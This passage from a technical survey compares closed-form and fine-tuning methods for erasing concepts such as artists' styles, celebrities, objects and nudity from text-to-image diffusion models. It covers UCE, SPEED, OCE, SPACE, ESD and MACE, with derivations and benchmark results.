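Without the protected set, only the first and third terms remain. Together they make up TIME, an earlier method that resists all changes to the matrix equally. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) developed it in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* to change what a model assumes when the prompt doesn't specify a detail, such as that roses are red. The user supplies a source prompt, "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses". TIME then adjusts the key and value matrices, which contain 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters, in about 0.4 seconds.

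Orgad and colleagues tested TIME on 104 such edits, one at a time. An edit that turns dogs green should also turn puppies green (a related prompt) but not cats (a neighbouring prompt). They used CLIP to determine whether each picture matched the source description or the destination description. TIME changed 88% of pictures for the edited prompt and 69% for related prompts. For neighbouring prompts, the share of pictures that stayed as they should fell from 90% to 68%.

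They then summed 82 edits into one calculation. The edits still worked, with 89% efficacy and 75% generality, but specificity dropped to 47%. CLIP was choosing between two descriptions, so it matched more than half of the images of neighbouring concepts to an attribute from an edit meant for a different concept.

Raising $\lambda$ enough to improve specificity also reduces generality. On eight validation edits, values from 0.01 to 10 gave similar results. Going from 0.1 to 100,000 raised specificity from 65% to 75% but cut generality from 68% to 33%. The penalty restricts changes in every direction equally, including the directions required for the edit.

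Gandikota and colleagues come close to isolating the value of a protected list in an experiment on gender balance. They measured how far the pictures for 35 professions deviated from an equal split, relative to the 50% goal. The average deviation was 0.67 for the unedited model, 0.44 after TIME and 0.31 after TIME with a protected list. UCE reached 0.22, but it also adjusted the strength of the edit separately for each profession. The gain may not be the same size for erasure, because this experiment tested debiasing.

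### MEMIT and the statistics of everything else

Language-model researchers had already met the problem of making thousands of edits at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a method called MEMIT for rewriting facts, such as which sport Michael Jordan plays. They treat a layer's weight matrix as a memory that maps an input vector for a subject to an output vector for what the model knows about it. If the columns of $C_E$ are the inputs for the new facts, and the columns of $R$ are the gaps between the desired and current outputs, the update is

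$$\Delta W=R\,C_E^{\top}\big(C_EC_E^{\top}+C_0\big)^{-1}$$

This is UCE's update with $C_0$ in place of the sum over protected concepts. In MEMIT, $C_0$ stands for every fact the layer already stores. No list of those facts exists, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C_0$ by averaging $kk^{\top}$ over a random sample of the layer's inputs $k$ and multiplying by a weight, typically 15,000. The more often a direction occurs in ordinary text, the harder it becomes to change. TIME's identity matrix amounts to assuming that all directions are equally common, while UCE lets the editor specify which concepts to protect.

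MEMIT's derivation has to assume that training left the old matrix at the least-squares optimum for the old facts. Gandikota and colleagues make a similar assumption in their comparison, but UCE doesn't need it. UCE defines the right output for a protected concept as whatever the old matrix produces, so the old matrix already fits the protected set perfectly.

Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to write 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. The edited model rated the new fact as more probable than the true one in 98.9% of cases. For related subjects, whose facts should have stayed the same, it rated the true fact as more probable in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before the edits. ROME, MEMIT's predecessor, scored about 50% on both measures when they applied it 10,000 times in a row.

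*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME also differs from MEMIT in imposing each new fact as an exact equation, which MEMIT relaxes to least squares. According to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), thousands of exact equations would probably conflict or badly damage the model. Exactness can help when there are only a few edits, where ROME's changes held up better under rephrasing than MEMIT's.

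The edits are computationally easier in image models than in language models. MEMIT has to search for each fact's desired output by gradient descent, and it edits the layers in order because a change in one alters the input to the next. Editing the 10,000 facts took 7.4 hours. UCE computes the desired output directly from the replacement concept, and it can edit each layer independently because the text embeddings don't change between cross-attention layers. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that the formula works for any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, and still includes UCE among its baselines.

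### Names with several tokens

The formula takes one vector per concept, but a concept's name usually has several tokens, each with its own embedding. TIME matches the embeddings of the source and destination prompts word by word. In the roses example, it pairs "roses" in the source prompt with "roses" in the destination prompt and discards the embedding of "blue". The edit still works because the text encoder has already mixed "blue" into the embedding of the word after it.

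An artist's name and the word "art" have no words in common, so UCE matches the last token of the target with the last token of the replacement. This makes sense because the text encoder builds each token's embedding from that token and the ones before it. In "Kelly McKernan", the first embedding that can reflect the full name is that of the surname's last token. UCE doesn't target the embedding of "Kelly", which should help preserve the model's output for other people called Kelly, although that embedding may still overlap with the targeted one.

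The rule works less well when a prompt gives only a surname, because the last token then lacks its usual context and its embedding changes only to the extent that it overlaps with the edited one. Another weakness appears with names such as "golf ball", where the edited vector is the one for "ball" and probably resembles the vector for "ball" in "tennis ball". Checking other phrases that end in the same word would show whether the edit has changed them too.

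Gandikota and colleagues don't specify whether the end-of-text embeddings, which carry much of a prompt's meaning, are edited the same way. The strong results on objects suggest that UCE affects them, either directly or through their overlap with the last token. A successor, RECE, finds embeddings that still produce the target after a UCE-style edit and erases those too.

### Erasing ten objects together

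Gandikota and colleagues tested object erasure on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes that includes church, parachute and tench (a fish). They used UCE to erase each class on its own, with no protected set, and generated 500 pictures per class. On average, a classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on the erased class and rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%, on the other nine. With the variant of the fine-tuning method ESD that leaves cross-attention unchanged, accuracy was 12.6% on the erased class and only 63.2% on the others. UCE's worst result was for the garbage truck, which the classifier still recognised in 14.8% of pictures.

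When they erased all ten classes in one calculation, accuracy fell to 4.0%. The CLIP score on everyday captions from MS-COCO fell only from 31.32 to 31.02, so the model still followed ordinary prompts. But because they erased every class, the test had no related concepts left to check for damage. When Bui and colleagues erased only five of the ten classes, UCE badly damaged the other five.

UCE still works well for erasing one object at a time. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports UCE's scores on five objects (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) from CIFAR-10, another standard set of image classes. On average, a classifier still found the erased object in 13% of pictures and the other objects in 98%.

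### From one artist to a thousand

The artist experiment shows where the method stops working. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some from the model and protected the rest. They then generated pictures from 30,000 everyday captions and used FID to compare them with real photographs.

| Artists erased | Artists protected | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
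| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

With up to 100 artists erased, the model still produces good pictures that mostly fit their captions, although a steady rise in LPIPS shows that the pictures are changing. The model collapses somewhere between 100 and 500 artists. The captions are everyday ones that rarely mention a painter, so by that point the damage has spread far beyond art.

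Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general ability to generate images. The formula provides a simpler explanation. A thousand embeddings can't all be linearly independent in a space of 768 dimensions, so erasing the targets conflicts with preserving the protected artists, as in the three-vector example. The shifts towards the shared replacement "art" also add up, both for ordinary words and for other painters.

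The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because each artist added to the erasure list is removed from the protected set. The model that erases 500 artists has five times as many targets as the one that erases 100, and a little over half as many protected artists. In a separate test with ten erased artists, a larger protected set reduced the damage to artists on neither list.

The table also doesn't cover art. Gandikota and colleagues report negligible interference for artists on neither list up to 50 erasures and a decline beyond 100, so the everyday scores are a poor guide to how many styles an editor can safely remove.

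### Styles, professions and nudity in one model

The word "unified" in the method's name refers to combining different kinds of edit. Only the desired output $v^*$ changes from one kind to another. For an artist it comes from "art", and for nudity from the empty prompt. For a profession such as "doctor", the editor keeps the original embedding $c$ and adds attribute embeddings $a_k$, such as those for "male" and "female", in adjustable amounts $\alpha_k$:

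$$v^*=W_0\,(c+\alpha_1a_1+\dots+\alpha_pa_p)$$

Erasure needs only one round of the calculation, but debiasing takes many because no formula gives the right amounts. In each round, UCE generates test pictures, uses CLIP to estimate the current gender ratio, adjusts the amounts and solves the least-squares problem again. When a profession comes within five percentage points of the goal, UCE moves it from the edit list to the protected set to keep later rounds from changing its gender ratio.

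Gandikota and colleagues combined edits for 100 artists, 35 professions and nudity in one model. Its average gender deviation was 0.27, compared with 0.22 for a model edited only for the professions. For a typical profession, these values correspond to gender splits of about 64 to 36 and 61 to 39. The number of pictures that NudeNet classified as nude fell by 58%, compared with 49% when nudity was the only edit.

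They present this as evidence that the combined edit works about as well as separate ones, and for the professions it does. But the combined edit doesn't target nudity any more strongly than the separate edit does, so the extra nine points in the nudity result are probably spillover from the artists and professions. That spillover helps here, but it could just as easily affect concepts the editor wanted to keep, as it did when Li and colleagues used UCE to erase 100 celebrities and also erased most of the people on the protected list.

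## Restricting the edit so that protected concepts cannot move

UCE minimizes the sum of erasure and preservation errors, so its solution can damage a protected concept somewhat if that improves erasure. SPEED, the closed-form edit by Li and colleagues, considers only weight changes that leave every protected output unchanged, and picks the one that erases best.

### Why least squares leaves an error

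Li and colleagues argue that UCE's preservation error, the sum of the squared shifts of all protected concepts, can't fall to zero. One target and one protected concept are enough to see why. Suppose both embeddings have length one, their cosine is $s$, and UCE penalises changes to the matrix with weight $\lambda$. The formula then moves the protected concept by

$$\frac{\lambda s}{(1+\lambda)^2-s^2}$$

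times the displacement intended for the target. With $s=0.8$ and $\lambda=0.5$, that is 25%, and the target itself covers only 53% of the distance to its replacement. The protected concept stays put only if $s$ or $\lambda$ is zero. Concepts that resemble each other don't have a cosine of zero, and UCE can do without $\lambda$ only if the listed embeddings span the whole space. Lists longer than that generally conflict anyway, as in the two-dimensional example.

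Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, prove a more general result for a single target. If a protected concept still overlaps with the target after the formula reweights the directions of the embedding space, the protected concept moves at least a certain fraction as far as the target does.

Each additional target adds a term of its own. With the matrix $A$ from UCE's solution, the total shift of a protected concept $c_j$ is

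$$\Delta W\,c_j=\sum_{c_i\in E}(v_i^*-W_0c_i)\,\big(c_i^{\top}A^{-1}c_j\big)$$

Li and colleagues describe these terms as accumulating, but they prove only that the error is above zero, not that it grows with the erase list. Experiments are needed to test whether it does. They also overlook that UCE's error is exactly zero when every target is perpendicular to every protected concept. Celebrities' names are unlikely to meet this condition, so the exception matters little in practice.

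### Deriving the null-space edit

The columns of the matrix $C_P$ are the protected embeddings, those of $C_E$ are the target embeddings, and those of $C_*$ are the targets' replacements. An edit $\Delta W$ leaves all protected outputs unchanged if $\Delta W\,C_P=0$, meaning every row of $\Delta W$ is perpendicular to every protected embedding.

To find the changes that satisfy this, SPEED calculates a singular value decomposition:

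$$C_PC_P^{\top}=U\Lambda U^{\top}$$

The columns of $U$ are 768 mutually perpendicular directions in embedding space. Each has a singular value on the diagonal of $\Lambda$, which measures how much of the protected set lies along that direction. A value of zero means that no protected embedding has any component there. These unused directions make up the null space. SPEED collects them in a matrix $\hat U$ and forms the projection

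$$\Pi=\hat U\hat U^{\top}$$

Multiplying an embedding by $\Pi$ keeps the part that lies in unused directions and discards the rest. Nothing remains of a protected embedding, so $\Pi C_P=0$. SPEED therefore changes the weights by $\Delta W\,\Pi$ instead of $\Delta W$, which leaves the protected outputs alone whatever $\Delta W$ is. The preservation term drops out of the objective:

$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \|(W_0+\Delta W\,\Pi)C_E-W_0C_*\|^2+\|\Delta W\,\Pi\|^2$$

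The second term keeps the change small and guarantees a unique answer. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta W\,\Pi=W_0(C_*-C_E)\,C_E^{\top}\,\Pi\,\big(C_EC_E^{\top}\Pi+I\big)^{-1}$$

For a single target $c$ with replacement $c^*$, this simplifies to

$$\Delta W\,\Pi=\frac{W_0(c^*-c)\,(\Pi c)^{\top}}{1+\|\Pi c\|^2}$$

This is nearly the single-edit formula from the first section, with $\Pi c$ in place of $c$. The edit acts on the target only through the part of its embedding that lies outside the span of the protected embeddings. If that part is small, moving the target all the way takes a large change to the weights, which puts unlisted concepts at greater risk. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that an exact constraint also preserves the output of any linear combination of protected embeddings.

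SPEED treats two further embeddings separately. Nothing comes before the start token, so its embedding is the same in every prompt. The empty prompt contributes to every step of classifier-free guidance. A shift in either would affect every picture the model makes, so SPEED stacks them in a matrix $C_2$ and adds the condition $(\Delta W\,\Pi)C_2=0$. Solving with Lagrange multipliers, the standard technique for equality constraints, gives

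$$\Delta W\,\Pi=W_0(C_*-C_E)\,C_E^{\top}\,\Pi\,Q\,M$$

$$M=\big(C_EC_E^{\top}\Pi+I\big)^{-1},\qquad Q=I-MC_2\big(C_2^{\top}\Pi MC_2\big)^{-1}C_2^{\top}\Pi$$

$M$ is the same inverse as before, and $Q$ removes the part of the change that would act on $C_2$. If the null space were exact, adding the two embeddings to the protected set would have the same effect. SPEED's null space is only approximate in practice, so the two embeddings need their own condition.

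### One free direction, then none

In the two-dimensional example, the target $(1,0)$ should become $(0,1)$, and its neighbours are $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. Protecting the first neighbour leaves only the perpendicular direction, $(0.6,-0.8)$, free to edit. The target has a component of 0.6 along that direction. Without the penalty on the size of the change, the null-space edit is the same matrix that UCE produced when it protected only this neighbour. The constraint therefore does not protect the other neighbour, which still moves towards the target's old output.

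Protecting both neighbours leaves no free direction. $\Pi$ is then zero, no change to the weights is possible, and the model goes on drawing the target. In general,

$$\text{free dimensions}=\text{embedding size}-\mathrm{rank}(C_P)$$

where the rank is the number of linearly independent protected embeddings. With embeddings of 768 entries, 100 protected celebrities leave at least 668 free dimensions. Each target needs a free dimension of its own if the editor wants to choose its replacement independently, so the two lists together still face the limit of 768 that applied to UCE. The difference is in what happens when the lists are too long. UCE spreads the error over everything on them, whereas an exact null-space edit leaves the protected concepts alone and fails to erase the targets.

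For other tasks, Li and colleagues use far longer protected lists, with 1,352 fictional characters and 1,734 artistic styles. Either list is long enough to span all 768 dimensions. SPEED therefore drops the concepts that the erasure would barely disturb and adds variations of the rest. It also counts a direction as free even if its singular value is not exactly zero, as long as the value is below 0.1 in the tests with few targets or below 0.0001 in the celebrity test.

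That second step weakens the guarantee. In the example with both neighbours protected, the singular values are 1.96 and 0.04. A cut-off of 0.1 reopens the direction with the smaller value, and the edit, again without the size penalty, becomes

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The target now reaches its replacement, but the two protected neighbours swap places. Each moves only a fifth as far as the target, but they started close together. Real embeddings differ in length, so the same cut-off may be safer or riskier for them. Zhang and colleagues show that, with such approximations, a protected concept can shift by at most the size of the change times the largest singular value of $C_P$ that the editor has treated as zero.

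### Ten, fifty and a hundred celebrities

Li and colleagues ran SPEED and its competitors on the celebrity test. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of pictures in which the detector still recognised the erased person, and the second is the percentage in which it recognised a person the edit was meant to keep.

| Method | 10 erased | 50 erased | 100 erased | Seconds for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
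| Original model | 91.99 / 89.66 | 93.08 / 89.66 | 90.18 / 89.66 | – |
| UCE | 0.20 / 71.19 | 0.00 / 31.94 | 0.00 / 20.92 | 2.1 |
| RECE | 0.34 / 67.43 | 1.03 / 19.77 | 2.43 / 23.71 | 11.0 |
| MACE | 1.62 / 87.73 | 3.41 / 84.31 | 4.80 / 80.20 | 1,736 |
| SPEED | 1.81 / 89.09 | 3.46 / 88.48 | 5.87 / 85.54 | 5.0 |

SPEED erases slightly less than MACE at every erase-list length but preserves more of the other concepts. It takes five seconds, while MACE, which trains an adapter for each target, takes 29 minutes. For someone who revises the erase list every week, the time saved probably matters more than the five-point difference in accuracy on the kept concepts.

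SPEED's protected set contains the people to be kept, so a perfect constraint would leave their accuracy at 89.66%, but it falls by four points. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with their own exact constraint and traced it to the text encoder. The constraint fixes the output for one vector per concept, but the encoder adds a vector for each token's position and mixes in information from other tokens. "Bill Murray" therefore has slightly different embeddings in "a sketch of Bill Murray" and "Bill Murray in an official photo", and an edit can change the outputs for these embeddings even if it preserves the output for the listed vector.

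The preservation floor does not fully explain UCE's collapse. Two hundred embeddings can easily be linearly independent in 768 dimensions, and if they are, a small $\lambda$ also makes the errors on the listed vectors small. But the model also stopped following ordinary prompts. With 100 celebrities erased, its CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 26.53 to 13.49, compared with 26.22 for SPEED. The damage must therefore extend well beyond the protected names, and shifts in the start token or the empty prompt could be part of the cause.

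*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* reports a rerun of the same test, in which UCE failed in the opposite way. With 100 celebrities erased, it kept 76.79% of the others recognisable but left 58.67% of the targets recognisable. The two teams probably weighted UCE's terms differently. Both results are bad, but the often-repeated 20.92% evidently depends on UCE's settings.

SPEED did better in that rerun, with 5.21% of targets and 92.67% of the other people still recognisable. The figures for MACE were 8.02% and 91.60%, so SPEED's lead in preserving the other people shrank from five percentage points to one. SPEED's preservation result is more dependable than its erasure result, because erasure was much weaker in the SELECT team's run.

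### Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob

A smaller test shows more clearly how changes to other concepts accumulate as more concepts are erased. Li and colleagues erased Snoopy, then Snoopy and Mickey Mouse, then those two and SpongeBob. They generated 800 pictures each of Pikachu and Hello Kitty and measured the FID against the original model's pictures (lower means less change).

| Erased | Pikachu, UCE | Pikachu, SPEED | Hello Kitty, UCE | Hello Kitty, SPEED |
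|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 19.06 | 16.81 | 27.86 | 21.74 |
| Snoopy, Mickey | 23.51 | 22.51 | 31.76 | 28.23 |
| Snoopy, Mickey, SpongeBob | 29.20 | 21.40 | 38.15 | 26.22 |

UCE does more damage with each added target. SPEED's damage grows when Mickey is added but shrinks slightly when SpongeBob is added, so it depends less on the number of targets. The human judges who found Snoopy gone from nearly all of SPEED's pictures also found Mickey gone from 98.40% and SpongeBob from 98.80%, about the same as for RECE. MACE did far worse here than with celebrities, and its FID for Hello Kitty reached 128.56 with three characters erased. Pikachu and Hello Kitty are popular enough that they were probably among SPEED's 1,352 protected characters, so this test too mostly measures how well SPEED protects concepts on its list.

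Li and colleagues erased the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet one at a time and measured the change in four other styles. SPEED had the lowest FID in ten of the twelve comparisons. UCE did better in the other two, which measured the change in Monet when Picasso was erased and in Picasso when Monet was erased.

The Van Gogh test also shows that the null-space constraint is not enough on its own. With the constraint alone and the full list of styles, the average FID for the other four painters was 50.43, worse than UCE's 44.46. Adding the conditions on the start token and the empty prompt lowered the FID to 48.17. It fell to 29.35 only after Li and colleagues also refined the protected set.

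SPEED edits only the value matrices, while UCE edits both keys and values, which gives SPEED an advantage in this comparison apart from its use of null spaces. When Li and colleagues let SPEED edit both, its average FID rose to 42.02, nearly as high as UCE's, though it still erased Van Gogh more fully than UCE did (a CLIP score of 26.24 against 28.10). Editing only the keys barely erased Van Gogh. Someone who already uses UCE might therefore try restricting it to the value matrices before switching to a new method.

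Three alternatives from 2026 try to improve on these edits in different ways. The people who proposed each method also ran the comparisons that favour it, as Li and colleagues did for SPEED. Two of the three sets of comparisons include SPEED, so people with no stake in its success have also tested it.

### Double projections

The method of Zhang and colleagues imposes the same condition as SPEED, $\Delta W\,C_P=0$, but has no penalty on the size of the change. For one target, the solution is

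$$\Delta W=\frac{W_0(c^*-c)\,(\Pi c)^{\top}}{\|\Pi c\|^2}$$

This formula differs from SPEED's single-target formula only in lacking the 1 in the denominator. The target therefore reaches its replacement exactly, as long as some part of it lies outside the protected set, whereas with SPEED it always falls a little short. But without the 1, the change can become very large when $\Pi c$ is small.

The other projection calculates the replacement, which the editor would otherwise have to choose. The editor lists several safe concepts and stacks their embeddings in a matrix $S$. The replacement is the point closest to the target among all linear combinations of them:

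$$c^*=S\,(S^{\top}S)^{+}S^{\top}c$$

The superscript $+$ denotes a pseudoinverse, which works even if the safe concepts aren't independent. With only one safe concept, the method uses that concept directly, as UCE does. This keeps the displacement short, which limits damage elsewhere.

If the protected neighbour $(0.8,0.6)$ in the two-dimensional example also serves as the safe concept, the neighbour on neither list moves by 0.30, compared with 0.66 when the replacement is $(0,1)$. But the model now generates the protected neighbour when prompted for the target. If the safe list consists of real people, prompts for an erased actor may well produce a blend of other actors, so a list of generic terms seems wiser.

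Zhang and colleagues erased the ten Imagenette classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one class at a time. A classifier still recognised the erased class in 0.8% of pictures, compared with 7.8% for UCE. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 6.7 for UCE. Most of the difference in erasure comes from golf balls, which UCE left recognisable in 56% of pictures. Without that class, the averages would be 0.9% for their method and 2.4% for UCE. The difference in preservation is spread more widely across the classes, so it is better evidence that the constraint helps. For five painters' styles, both methods did little damage, with average drops of 0.5 points for their method and 1.1 for UCE.

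They also tried the method on FLUX, where they edited the embedding layers instead of the attention matrices so that positions wouldn't interfere. It left 1.0% of the erased objects recognisable, compared with 23.9% for UCE, and accuracy on other objects fell by 0.6 points, compared with 2.2 for UCE. The edit took 7.4 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4, about as long as UCE, while AGE took an hour and a half. But these tests erased one target at a time and didn't include SPEED, so they don't show which of the two null-space methods works better for a hundred targets.

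### Rotating the outputs

Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE) doesn't add anything to the weights. It multiplies them by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which can rotate or mirror vectors but can't stretch them:

$$\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\ \|RW_0C_E-W_0C_*\|^2+\|RW_0C_P-W_0C_P\|^2$$

This is a classical problem, named after Procrustes, with a closed-form solution. The editor decomposes

$$W_0\big(C_*C_E^{\top}+C_PC_P^{\top}\big)W_0^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

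and sets $R=UV^{\top}$. Because $R$ preserves lengths and angles, any two concepts stay as far apart in the edited layer as they were before. UCE's unprotected edit in the two-dimensional example, which put both neighbours on the same point, is impossible here.

The evidence for rotation comes partly from images of a cat. Halving the weights in the key and value matrices barely changed the cat. Rotating each column of a matrix separately ruined the image, and rotating the whole matrix by a small amount changed what the image showed. These results suggest that directions carry the meaning and that the angles between them affect image quality, but the test covered only one concept and included no scores.

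An orthogonal matrix preserves angles but can still move a protected concept, because the same matrix applies to every output. In the two-dimensional example with both neighbours protected, the best orthogonal matrix swaps the coordinates, and it is the same matrix that the loosened null space gave. It keeps all the distances between concepts but exchanges the two protected neighbours. A real layer has hundreds of dimensions, so a rotation can turn the targets much more freely while hardly turning anything else.

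OCE adds two refinements. To protect ordinary language, it averages $cc^{\top}$ over all tokens in 30,000 everyday captions, much as MEMIT does with its sample of ordinary text. For long erase lists, it pushes the targets as a group towards the space that the replacements span, because one rotation can't match each of a hundred targets to its own replacement. In the test with 100 celebrities, this second change lowered the share of targets still recognised from 7.59% to 3.44% and raised accuracy on kept concepts from 91.37% to 94.42%. However, a prompt for a target may produce something between the replacements rather than one of them, so the method is less suitable for turning one specific concept into another.

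In the same test, OCE leads SPEED by just under two points on each measure, a gap that chance alone could produce with 500 pictures per group. OCE took 4.3 seconds and SPEED took 5.0. SPEED's time excludes preparing the protected set, but OCE also relies on a matrix calculated beforehand, which takes three seconds.

The difference is larger for single objects. Across five classes from CIFAR-10, including airplane, bird and cat, CLIP still recognised the erased object in 4.61% of OCE's pictures and 21.82% of SPEED's, and both methods kept over 98% of the other objects. SPEED erased cats almost completely but left airplanes recognisable in 57.78% of pictures. Its strict constraint may be the reason, since SPEED can use only the part of "airplane" that does not overlap with its protected set.

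### Sparse edits on a larger model

SPACE, the method in *Empty SPACE*, starts from the opposite problem. On SDXL, closed-form edits often protect other concepts well but hardly erase the target. SDXL has 340 million key and value weights, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the proposed explanation is that a least-squares edit spreads tiny changes over all of them. SPACE adds a penalty on the absolute size of every weight to UCE's objective $\mathcal L(W)$:

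$$\min_W\ \mathcal L(W)+\mu\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|$$

The absolute values rule out a one-step solution, so SPACE repeats two operations up to 1,000 times. It moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers $\mathcal L$, then moves each weight toward zero by a fixed amount, setting it to zero if it was already closer than that. The process takes less than two minutes and leaves 80% to 90% of the key and value weights at zero.

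The penalty applies to the weights themselves rather than to their changes, so it removes much of what the original model used for every concept. Only the other terms in the objective preserve the protected concepts. The protected styles were still degraded when enough weights had reached zero, and they recovered only with more rounds.

After an edit to erase Van Gogh from SDXL, CLIP still recognised his style in 92% of pictures with SPEED, 86% with UCE and 72% with SPACE. It recognised Picasso's style, which the edit was not meant to erase, in 100%, 98% and 58% of pictures respectively. When Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso were all on the erase list, SPACE reduced them to 54%, 54% and 30%. Among painters not on the list, Hokusai stayed at 100% and Warhol fell from 98% to 80%. SPACE therefore erases painters' styles more strongly than the other closed-form edits, but none of these results shows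 a style fully removed with related styles left intact.

SPACE's edited weights do take up less storage, 188 megabytes instead of UCE's 630, which helps a company that stores a separate edit for each customer. In a test on SDXL, SPACE also left the fewest pictures containing nudity, 16 compared with 37 for UCE, 51 for SPEED and 61 for the original model. SPACE and UCE used different wording, though. SPACE replaced "nude woman" with "woman with clothes", while UCE targeted "nudity" because the more specific wording had made its results worse.

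## Training one adapter per concept and merging them

Closed-form editing uses only text embeddings. Fine-tuning trains the model further and penalises it for drawing the target concept, so it can also use information from inside the image, such as which regions attend to the concept's name. But ordinary fine-tuning works poorly when there are many concepts to erase, so newer methods train a small adapter for each concept and merge them afterwards.

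Fine-tuning a model to erase a hundred concepts one after another can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which later rounds undo earlier erasures and also damage concepts that nobody wanted to erase. Each round starts from the previous round's weights, but nothing in its training rewards the model for keeping earlier targets erased. Training on all the targets together, with one chosen at random at each step, avoids this forgetting, but the hundred targets then produce conflicting updates to the same matrices.

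Lu and colleagues tried existing methods both ways, erasing targets one after another and training on them jointly, and found the results about equally mediocre. They give no figures for erasing targets one after another, so the published evidence mostly concerns joint training, which gives erratic results. When Lu and colleagues used a fine-tuning method called Forget-Me-Not to erase 100 artists, its scores matched the unedited model's exactly, which suggests that it had erased nothing. When Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same method to erase 64 concepts in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, it broke the model, and their classifiers recognised none of the celebrities or objects, including the 200 that the model should still have drawn.

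### ESD and Concept Ablation

Two fine-tuning methods from 2023 still serve as baselines. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD, which trains the model to respond to the target's name with the noise prediction

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

The bracketed term is the difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies, but here it has the opposite sign. A frozen copy of the original model supplies both predictions, so erasing a concept requires only its name. The ESD-x version trains the cross-attention layers and mainly affects prompts that contain the name. The ESD-u version trains the other layers and weakens the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, which makes it suitable for erasing nudity.

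A larger $\eta$ erases more of the target concept but also does more damage to other concepts. With ESD-u, $\eta=1$ removed 83% of nudity and lowered a classifier's accuracy on ten kinds of object by 7%, while $\eta=10$ removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%. *Obliviate* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for autoregressive image models, which generate a picture piece by piece instead of denoising it.

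Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, train the model to treat the target as its replacement. To erase Grumpy Cat, their method, Concept Ablation, generates pictures of ordinary cats, adds noise and minimises the difference between the predictions for the two names:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w_t\,\big\|\mathrm{sg}\big[\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c^*)\big]-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c)\big\|\Big]$$

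Here $c$ is the target, $c^*$ is its replacement and $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the timestep. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the replacement's prediction as fixed, so the loss adjusts only the target's prediction. A second loss, on ordinary captioned cat pictures, helps the model still generate cats from the word "cat", even though the target's name contains it.

Kumari and colleagues also erased four characters from one model and four painters' styles from another by pooling the training images and training for longer. Accuracy on related concepts held up in both models. In Lu and colleagues' test with a hundred artists, however, Concept Ablation lowered the CLIP score for the erased styles only from 29.63 to 29.26. Lu and colleagues used each method's recommended settings, so the training may have been too short for that many targets.

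### Cleaning the words around a name

MACE, by Lu and colleagues, starts with a calculation, then trains an adapter for each target, and ends with a second calculation. The first calculation deals with the information that a name adds to the embeddings of other words in the prompt. In "Bill Clinton giving a speech", the embeddings of "giving", "a" and "speech" all carry some information about Clinton, because CLIP's text encoder mixes earlier tokens into later ones.

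MACE pairs each of these embeddings, $f_i$, with the embedding $g_i$ that the same word has in "a person giving a speech". It then looks for a matrix that treats the first like the second:

$$\min_{W'}\ \sum_i\|W'f_i-W_0g_i\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_j\|W'p_j-W_0p_j\|^2$$

The vectors $p_j$ come from everyday captions, and the second sum preserves their outputs. This is UCE's objective with different vectors, so the same kind of formula solves it.

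Words before the name have the same embedding in both prompts, so the first sum only penalizes changes to the matrix's output for those words. MACE also omits the embeddings of the name itself at this stage, to protect other concepts that share part of the name.

For celebrities and artists, Lu and colleagues add a third sum for a protected set. As in the later versions of the celebrity test, this set is the same 100 celebrities or artists they use to test whether the model keeps concepts it wasn't meant to erase. The weight on this sum has to grow with the number of concepts erased, so they set it to 0.8 for one celebrity, 8 for ten and 20 for a hundred.

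### Training an adapter to suppress attention

The name itself still works after this cleaning. To disable it, MACE trains a LoRA adapter for each target, which adds a product of two thin matrices to the cleaned weights:

$$\hat W=W'+\Delta W,\qquad \Delta W=U D$$

The down-projection $D$ reduces an embedding to $r$ numbers, and the up-projection $U$ turns those numbers into a change in the key or value. Lu and colleagues use $r=1$, so each adapter can detect only one direction in embedding space and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the key or value.

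For each target, MACE generates eight pictures with the original model, and a segmentation tool called Grounded-SAM outlines the target in each. MACE adds noise to a picture, feeds it to the cleaned model and reads off the attention maps, which record how strongly each token influences each patch of the image. The adapter then trains for 50 steps (120 for nudity) to minimise

$$\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{l}\big\|A^{i}_{t,l}\odot M\big\|_F^2$$

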